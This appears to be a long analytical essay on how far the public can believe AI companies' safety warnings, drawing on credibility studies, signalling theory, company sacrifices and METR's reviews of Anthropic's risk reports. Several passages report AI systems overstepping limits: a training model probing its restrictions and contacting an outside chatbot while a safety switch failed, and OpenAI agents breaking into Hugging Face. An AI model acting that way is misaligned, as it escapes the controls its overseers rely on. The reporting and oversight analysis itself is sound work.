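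*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (2006), by Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, is the closest classic study of effects on the company's own reputation, as opposed to belief in the danger. It found that charitable giving improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when the motives were unclear, and made the image worse when they seemed insincere. Supporting a cause closely tied to the company's business, such as a tobacco company funding cancer research, was especially likely to backfire if people heard about it from the company. Spending more on the cause than on advertising it could prevent this.

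An AI company that pays for research into the dangers of AI is in much the same position as the tobacco company. The study implies that such a company should let others publicise the work, and that a safety programme with a large advertising budget could harm the company. But the participants were judging companies, not whether smoking causes cancer, so people might think less of an AI company for issuing a warning and still believe the warning.

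### When the speaker matters less

Later studies found that the speaker does not always matter. In an experiment reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students read two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Those who did not expect to discuss it relied more on whether they liked the speaker. A legislator about to vote on an AI bill might therefore care less about Altman's character than someone who sees him on television for ten seconds. However, the experiment tested likability, not bias, and even a very attentive legislator has to rely on a company's word about tests that nobody else can run.

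The listener's existing opinion also matters. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) reported two experiments in which a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive, less persuasive or no different from a less credible one, apparently depending on what listeners already thought. Most Americans were already uneasy about AI, so a distrusted executive may not have needed to do much persuading.

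*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first read it, but later tended to separate the content from its source and accept it. Someone who dismissed Altman's warnings in 2023 might hold the same fears in 2026 without remembering that he had voiced them.

Listeners can also correct for a bias instead of rejecting the speaker. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separated a source's expertise, meaning how closely its reports track the facts, from its bias, meaning how far they tend to err in one direction. Suppose a company always rates a danger 20 points too high on a 100-point scale. Its ratings are still very useful to anyone who knows to subtract 20. A pollster who asks only whether people "trust" AI leaders cannot distinguish those who reject what the leaders say from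 those who believe it after correcting for bias.

### The missing experiment on AI companies

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how people respond to the same AI warning, or the same endorsement of a law, when it comes from an AI company and when it comes from someone else, though several studies come close.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, or no text. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The average without any text was 8.5, and the texts changed it by the following number of points:

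| Text | From a journalist | From a scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.7 | +20.4 |
| Negative | −30.4 | −28.4 |

The content of the text affected people's responses far more than who delivered it. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger clearly affected only one, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. But the messengers were a scientist and a journalist, neither of whom obviously profits from frightening people about AI, so the result cannot show how people would respond to a company that does.

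The negative texts also made participants less inclined to use AI in future. This counts somewhat against the theory that warnings are good advertising, although the texts were about energy use rather than dangerous abilities.

An experiment within the June Verasight survey tested the effect of naming a proposal's backer, though the backer was a politician. Respondents considered a law that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. The survey told only some of them that Senator Bernie Sanders had suggested it. Naming Sanders lowered support from 69% to 64% overall, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). If about half the sample saw each version, chance alone could produce a gap of five points, so the overall result is uncertain. The larger drop among Republicans is more convincing, although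 it comes from fewer people. It suggests that a disliked sponsor can reduce support for a proposal while leaving much of that support intact.

Only one of these studies tested a message that cited warnings from the heads of AI companies. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. The new script worked much better, and many participants were horrified.

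An attack that had really happened would plausibly impress people more than an executive's forecast, but Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it made other changes that may explain some of the improvement. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising.

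Other studies don't separate the speaker's effect from the message's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts passages by different writers, but each writer made a different argument. After a Harvard talk on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). No comparison group heard the same talk from an AI company, and people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical.

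A better experiment would be simple to design. Researchers would attribute the same warning at random to the head of a frontier company, the head of a chip company, a university scientist or nobody. Participants would first estimate how much the speaker would gain from being believed. They would then answer separate questions about whether the danger is real, whether the speaker believes in it, why the speaker raised it, and whether they support a particular law. If naming the frontier company lowered belief in the speaker's sincerity but not in the danger, that would confirm a pattern for which the polls offer only suggestive evidence.

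The experiment would need more than 6,200 people, about 1,560 in each of four groups. If half of those who read the scientist's version thought the danger was real, a sample that size would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points when the company delivers the warning. Adding reassurances from the same speakers, to see whether people discount Jensen Huang's reassurances as heavily as Amodei's warnings, would double the sample needed.

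### Conservatives, the left, safety researchers and China

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has not persuaded most Trump voters that AI is safe. Landymore reports that 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. The gap was wider on pausing development, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted. A conservative column in The Blaze traced the right's distrust of technology companies to fights over social media censorship and to corporate campaigns for political causes. Despite that distrust, it quoted Musk's and Amodei's estimates of the risk of catastrophe as reasons for public unease.

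Republicans were also particularly wary of Anthropic. In the Verasight survey, 38% of them trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether an AI model was safe, and only 9% trusted Anthropic more. Yet 87% supported independent review of powerful models. The conservatives in the Engagious groups also grudgingly accepted specific measures, though they distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation" as an idea.

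Critics on the left disagree about whether the danger is real. Some think the companies exaggerate it. Sanders accepts that it is real and blames the companies' owners. He told a forum in Washington in September that a handful of the richest people in the world were making nearly all the decisions about AI in pursuit of more wealth and power, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined the same forum. In *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, the consumer group Public Citizen objects that, after warning people, the companies spent heavily on lobbying and set up what it calls phony coalitions.

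Many safety researchers, unlike the critics of hype, complain that the companies do too little about the danger they describe. When Coxon quit Anthropic, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His statement is useful evidence that they are sincere, because he knew them and was attacking the company. It also makes the company's conduct look worse, since people who thought the danger was imaginary would have a better excuse for carrying on. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Colleagues who agree with him care less about the motive behind a warning than about whether the company will stop.

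Chinese audiences have a reason for suspicion that most Americans lack, because American proposals for AI safety often include measures to keep advanced chips out of China. The package that Engagious tested included stronger export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that such a package was meant to hold China back, even if the people proposing it were sincere about safety. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried instead that the United States would restrain itself while China faced no binding limits. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

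## Safety statements that cost the company something or can be checked

A listener in Beijing or Washington who distrusts an AI company's words can look instead at what the company has given up. Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* gave economists a model for this, with education as its main subject. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how long the applicant studied. In Spence's best-known example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and each unit of education costs the less able workers 1 and the more able ½.

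Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Less able workers would have to spend 1.5 on the education to earn an extra 1, so they don't get it. More able workers would spend only 0.75, so they do. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught nobody anything useful. This works only because the education costs the less able workers more. If it cost everyone the same, either everyone would get it or nobody would.

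The same condition applies to an AI company that delays a model or turns down a contract. Suppose that being believed is worth 100 to any company, and that some act of restraint costs a sincere company 60 and an insincere one 140 (the figures are invented). Only the sincere company gains by acting, so observers who see the act can be sure of its sincerity. Now suppose the act also improves the company's brand and attracts recruits, which is worth 50 to either company:

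| | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being believed | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the act | 60 | 140 |
| Gain from acting | 40 | −40 |
| Cost after the benefit of 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Gain from acting, with the benefit | 90 | 10 |

The insincere company now pays 90 to gain 100, so it imitates the sincere one, and observers learn nothing from the act. Writing V for the value of being believed, c for the cost and g for the side benefit, only the sincere company acts when

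c(sincere) − g < V < c(insincere) − g

With these figures, an insincere company gains by imitating a sincere one once the side benefit exceeds 40. It can also gain if trust becomes more valuable. A company about to sell shares might value being believed at 150 instead of 100, and an insincere company would then gain 10 even without any benefit to its brand. The same sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity in the months before a share sale than when no sale is planned.

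A company that delays a model loses the same sales whether or not its safety concerns are sincere, but a company that fears its model also gets something it wants, a lower chance of disaster. An insincere company therefore has less reason to delay. Outside inspection is a clearer case, because it does little harm to a company with nothing to hide and a lot of harm to one whose records contradict its public statements.

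A company that makes no sacrifice may still be sincere. If the act cost the sincere company 120, it would not act either. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signalling theory to AI companies, notes that competition can leave even well-intentioned companies unable to afford better practices.

### Ways to pay for being believed

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report for CSET by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines how governments and AI companies can make their intentions credible. It describes four ways a signal can be costly, which differ mainly in when the sender pays and whether it can recover the cost.

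A company ties its hands when it publicly makes a promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test its models. The company loses nothing while it keeps the promise, so the promise is credible only if somebody would notice a breach and make the company suffer for it. A company can also openly withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause unilaterally.

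Sunk costs are paid at the start and cannot be recovered, whatever the company does later. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI. Such spending shows that the company took testing seriously when it paid, but it does not oblige anyone to act on the test results.

Installment costs are costs that a company commits to bear in the future. CSET's examples are long-term verification of AI systems and tools that account for how data centres use their AI chips. Observers can keep checking whether the company is meeting its commitment, so these costs are more informative over time than a single large one.

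A company pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them through what it does afterwards. For example, a company that invests in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand, may later find them easier to repair and sell. This is the side benefit described in the worked example, so an insincere company might make the same investment.

CSET wrote mostly for governments, and its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently. A government that breaks a public promise may lose an election or an ally, but a company may lose very little if its customers care mainly about price.

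### The delayed release of Claude

The CSET report's example from the AI industry, which caused a quarrel at OpenAI, was Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude only in March 2023. The report said that by waiting until another company was selling a similarly capable product, Anthropic had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The report classed the lost business as an installment cost.

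Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI's safety efforts and praised Anthropic's. He told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her, and that criticism from a board member was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the report as an academic analysis. Senior people at OpenAI discussed whether to remove her, but on 17 November she and three other directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. He returned within days, and she left the board. Toner later said that after the report appeared, Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out.

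Altman's reaction suggests that he thought a reputation for restraint was very valuable to a competitor. But Anthropic could not have expected the delay to improve its reputation much in 2022, because few people had heard of Claude and so few would notice that it had not been released. The delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a well-publicised one would have been. However, hardly anyone foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less by waiting than it did, and only the loss it expected is evidence of its intentions.

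### Sacrifices in 2026

The Claude case suggests four questions to ask about any act of restraint: what the company lost, whether it foresaw the loss, whether it recovered the loss, and whether an insincere company would have done the same. The last question matters most, and the other three help to answer it.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a public exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin had listed conduct that he thought contradicted Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the leaked draft bill. Amodei replied with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a commercial cost, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's list. He called the spending ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic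 could have handled some matters better, including the bill.

Anthropic's strict biology filters are perhaps the best example on Amodei's list. They block requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, but they also block so many innocent ones that scientists joke about them. Amodei wrote that competitors win customers by advertising looser filters. Anthropic loses business every day by keeping its filters strict and gets little praise for it, and any biologist can check that they block innocent requests. A company worried only about lawsuits would want filters too, but it would have less reason to keep them this strict.

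Amodei also listed the decision to hold back Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had in February but did not sell generally until June. He thought the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months. However, Project Glasswing also brought Anthropic large partners and enormous publicity, so the decision resembles the version of the worked example that includes the side benefit. Nobody outside the company can say whether that benefit was large enough to make imitation worthwhile. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a lot for the items on the list, but thought that other considerations had forced the decision in several cases.

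### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to phase out its products within six months. OpenAI took the Pentagon's contract. Andrei Savine concluded in his newsletter *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that Anthropic had shown itself "willing to bleed for its principles", although he otherwise attacked the company for dropping its safety commitment a few days earlier.

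The Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with the label before the company gave its final answer, so Anthropic had a good idea of what it risked by refusing. The label could have affected its business well beyond one contract, because other military suppliers might have had to stop using Claude. Amodei later wrote that the company's stance could have seriously damaged its future.

Anthropic seems to have recovered most of what it lost. Investors still valued it very highly when it filed to go public a few months later, and Savine's praise is an example of the goodwill it earned. But it could not have relied on that outcome in February. An insincere company would probably have accepted the terms, or found wording that let both sides claim victory. Even an insincere company might have refused if it feared that its staff would leave, which is a real possibility when so many of them joined because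 of its principles.

The refusal is the best evidence among the acts considered here that Anthropic will accept a large loss to keep a promise. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe AI could escape human control, because a company could oppose mass surveillance without believing that. It also does not prove that OpenAI cared less about surveillance or weapons. OpenAI said its own agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The two companies may have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's assurances were good enough.

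### A penalty that nobody chose

The US limits on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 also cost Anthropic money, and took both models off the market for about two weeks. The Commerce Department removed the limits on 30 June, after repeated policy changes that Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described as volatile. Anthropic did not choose the limits and argued against them, and an insincere company with the same models would have suffered the same losses. The episode is therefore almost no evidence about Anthropic's intentions, though its defenders sometimes count it among the company's sacrifices.

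The episode does bear on whether safety warnings benefit the company that makes them. If officials restricted the models partly because Anthropic had spent months describing how dangerous such models were, its warnings hurt its business. LeCun assumed this connection when he remarked that Amodei had brought the trouble on himself. But participants in *american government takes down claude fable*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, debated how much of the decision came from hostility left over from the Pentagon dispute, and one pointed out that nobody in the discussion knew. If hostility was the main cause, the June losses were a delayed result of February's refusal.

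The restrictions fell on Anthropic, the company that talked most about danger. By the Financial Times' count, it used words about risk, regulation and safety at about eight times OpenAI's rate. But two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic's Mythos had also done best in the British government's hacking tests, which would have worried officials regardless of what Amodei wrote.

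### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training a model to find obscure information without access to the internet. When the searches failed, the model began to probe its restrictions. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and then sent 18 more requests for help with the task. An automatic safety switch failed to go off, and staff shut the test down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October.

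OpenAI chose to pause training and must have known that its competitors would keep working. It lost at most 11 days and got better security in exchange. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had AI agents attack its own training systems, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service they examined. Repairing these weaknesses made another break-in like the one at Hugging Face less likely.

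A company that cared only about money might well have paused too. OpenAI had just learned that its controls could still fail, two months after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. So the pause is fairly weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believe. It is better evidence that OpenAI is able to stop during a race, which many people doubted any company would do.

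The details that OpenAI published may be more informative than the pause. A company concerned only with its image would have preferred not to mention that its safety switch had failed, or that staff took two and a half hours to respond to an alert. It might still have published these details if it expected them to leak.

OpenAI also gave up live internet access in frontier training, which is an ongoing sacrifice rather than a one-time one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents can practise. OpenAI may be giving up little, since it says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet. The company will restore access when its safeguards have improved enough to justify it, but it has not said what would count as enough, so outsiders could not easily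 tell whether it had restored access too early.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model in January 2027 instead of November 2026. The announcement looks at first like better evidence than OpenAI's pause, because no accident had forced the delay. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution and said he would extend it if the safety and security work was unfinished by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of one. Sacks had challenged the companies to slow down alone if they believed their warnings, and Anthropic took a small step in that direction.

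Anthropic's losses from the delay were probably limited, because it continued with smaller research projects and kept selling Fable 5.2, which it had released on 9 November. It also got useful work done. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Part of the aim was to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so even a company with no interest in public safety would want to protect them.

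The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a year and still make about as much progress in the other 46 as it used to make in 92. It is losing less than six weeks of progress, because only the main training run has stopped.

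Estimating what the delay cost cannot rule out the sceptic's claim that Anthropic simply missed its schedule. If the chips or the data were not ready in November, the delay cost nothing, and announcing it as a precaution was free publicity shortly before a share sale. The outside evaluators whom Amodei has promised to admit could settle this by checking the training plans from October. If they found that everything had been ready, the delay would be much better evidence of a sacrifice, though a modest one.

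### A researcher who resigned

Individuals can make costly statements too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. A researcher who leaves a frontier company gives up a very large salary and often shares, and Coxon left about a month before Anthropic's share filing. In posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he said that the industry's fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press but expressed more fear in private.

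Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Anthropic researcher leaves over fears of ‘uncontrolled’ artificial intelligence*, a Greek account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal. But he had concluded that no company could safely build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

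Some people suspected the resignation was orchestrated. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) called the warnings from Anthropic's current and former employees "manufactured concerns", though it did not say outright that the company had arranged Coxon's exit. The best argument for the suspicion is the timing, since Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after the resignation. He also asked for much the same remedy as Coxon, joint action by governments and the industry.

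But people who share a workplace and the same worries will often reach the same conclusion at about the same time. A company staging a resignation would also have chosen less damaging statements. Coxon said that Anthropic was gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger's reply drew attention to the missing plan, just as the company was preparing to ask investors for money. Secretly arranging this would have been reckless, because shareholders who later lost money could have used the deception against Anthropic in court. No evidence has emerged that anyone arranged it.

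Coxon may have gained something from leaving, such as fame and a clear conscience. Those gains would make his sacrifice smaller than his salary suggests, but would hardly cancel it. The resignations that followed are also hard to explain as one company's publicity. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company in October. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* notes that Robinson was not especially worried about extinction and had concluded from more ordinary failures that OpenAI was too careless. Because he and Coxon left different companies for different reasons, their resignations are better evidence of a problem than if both had made the same argument.

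None of this shows how many of Coxon's colleagues disagree with him. Most of them stayed, but Hubinger stayed even though he agreed with Coxon, so staying is not a reliable sign that someone is unworried.

### Checking a claim instead of paying for it

Observers can ignore a company's motives if somebody can check what it says. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom modelled a seller who may keep quiet about a product but cannot lie, because buyers can verify any claim. Sellers with the best products disclose their quality. Buyers then assume that silent sellers have worse products, so those with the next best products disclose theirs too, and this continues until only sellers with the worst products are silent. Buyers end up knowing the quality of every product without having to trust the sellers.

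The argument fails if a seller has an honest reason for silence, and AI companies have several. A full account of how a model works could help a competitor copy it or a criminal misuse it. Outsiders who see a blacked-out page cannot tell whether it hides a trade secret or bad news. An independent reviewer who has read the page can at least tell them whether the hidden text matters.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much such a reviewer can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. It based this on claims that the models probably couldn't do serious harm without anyone noticing, that severe hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

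Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

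METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe because it is not yet good enough at causing harm, its safety is no reason to expect more capable models to be safe. A legislator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know which reason applied.

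METR's other reviews followed a similar pattern, with Anthropic's conclusions holding up better than its arguments. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

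These checks have serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request. Still, a company with a veto may let the public see only the reviews it can tolerate, and nobody can say whether Anthropic would have let METR publish a finding that the risk was high.

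Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily the following month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could also make it. Readers of the assessment have to rely on METR's judgment of the removed evidence instead of Anthropic's.

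SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not independent enough to deserve that trust. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and added that METR has too few staff for the job.

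METR's findings are some evidence in its favour. METR reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, which a reviewer eager to please would have played down. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. But in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR endorsed the company's main conclusion, so readers have yet to see how METR or Anthropic would behave if METR did not.

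Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Only a law could take that power away from Anthropic, and Amodei has asked for one. In the meantime, observers would have good grounds for suspicion if Anthropic suddenly withdrew METR's access, because a company whose records would embarrass it has more reason to shut evaluators out than one with nothing to hide.

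## How a company's past statements affect belief in its new ones

Most listeners cannot inspect a company's models, but they can look up its past statements and check whether its predictions came true, whether it kept its promises, and whether its positions changed when its interests did.

A company's past predictions are evidence of how well it understands AI. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the software industry, but Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's own code contributions in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Amodei was right about the direction but expected the change too soon. A listener who allows for that can still learn something from his next forecast, though an accurate forecaster may be unreliable in other ways.

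Kept promises are evidence that a company will keep its next one, at least when that promise is no harder to keep than the earlier ones. Steady positions are harder to interpret. When the Associated Press asked what the AI companies gained from their warnings, an Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Such consistency is good evidence of sincerity only if the company's interests changed in that time. If customers and recruits valued its caution all along, the company never had a reason to change its message.

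### Building trust and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a speaker who repeatedly advises the same listener. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Some decisions matter much more than others. After each decision, the listener learns whether the advice was true, and a speaker caught lying loses the listener's trust.

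An enemy therefore has a reason to be honest for a while. Let x be what it would gain from a lie now, and V what it could still gain later from being believed. Lying pays only when

x > V

Suppose misleading legislators about a minor bug is worth 1 to an insincere AI company, and misleading them about a dangerous new model is worth 50. If the company expects to have such a model soon, it will report the bug truthfully, then lie about the model to "cash in on" its reputation, in Sobel's phrase.

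This is why a good record on small matters proves less about large ones. Suppose a listener gives a company a 50% chance of being sincere, and sincere companies always tell the truth. The effect of a true statement depends on how often an insincere company would have told the truth in the same situation (the figures are invented):

| Chance that an insincere company tells the truth | Belief in sincerity after one true statement | After ten |
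|---|---|---|
| 100% (nothing to gain by lying) | 50% | 50% |
| 90% (minor matter) | 53% | 74% |
| 20% (major matter) | 83% | over 99% |

A company gains more credibility from one true statement on a major matter than from ten on minor ones. OpenAI's admission that a safety switch had failed should therefore add more to its credibility than years of accurate reports on harmless models.

Under this model, a company's statements also seem to warrant more caution when it expects to have little use for trust later, because V is then smaller. The company might be close to bankruptcy, or it might expect to be so far ahead that nobody could refuse to deal with it. Anthropic described the second possibility in a 2023 pitch deck for investors. According to TechCrunch, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company that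 believed this would have the least reason to protect its reputation when its models were most dangerous.

AI companies fit the model imperfectly. They are neither friends nor enemies of the public, since their staff would suffer in a catastrophe too. Listeners also seldom learn quickly whether a warning was true, so a company can go years without gaining or losing trust.

### Changes of mind and reversals of convenience

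Companies have good reason to change their positions on AI as evidence accumulates, but any company can describe a profitable reversal as something it has learned. Observers can ask whether the company said in advance what would change its view, because then it cannot make up the reason afterwards. They can also check whether new evidence came before the change and supports it, and whether the change suited the company's business.

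A change that suits the business may still be right, but an insincere company would probably have made it too, so observers have to rely on the other tests.

### OpenAI from licensing to pacing

In February 2023 Altman published an essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks. He wrote that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. That May he asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI and could revoke licences.

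In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to research how to control AI smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

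The pledge named a team that no longer exists, and outsiders could not check how much that team received. OpenAI could still argue that the four years do not end until July 2027 and that safety work elsewhere in the company counts towards the total. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* adds that OpenAI twice changed the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, without announcing it publicly.

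In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before AI releases would be "disastrous". He was answering a question about a heavy-handed, European-style system, so he might still have accepted a narrow licence for the most powerful models. Even so, his emphasis had changed markedly in two years.

Altman had not told the senators in 2023 what would make him oppose prior approval, and the new evidence by 2025 was mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to those of the American leaders, which strengthened the argument that delay would help China. But in February OpenAI had reported that its own models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which strengthened the case for licences. Opposing prior approval also suited OpenAI, which had many more products to release and faced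 a new administration hostile to regulation. Altman's reversal looks more like a response to those interests than to what OpenAI had learned about the danger.

Altman's support for pacing in September 2026 is easier to believe. His 2023 essay had foreseen an agreement among leading developers to slow down, and his 2026 statement came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI may also have had commercial motives. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and influence over the rules before selling shares. Karpf noted that Anthropic was outcompeting OpenAI, and a slowdown that binds everyone can help a company that has fallen behind. Altman's 2025 position may be the exception, since his 2023 and 2026 positions are fairly close, but listeners still have reason to wonder what he would tell Congress if the political mood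 changed again.

### Two accounts of the dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, less than three weeks after Altman endorsed pacing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had signed the employees' petition for slower development. Balesni had been arguing that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, which developers can check for signs of misbehaviour.

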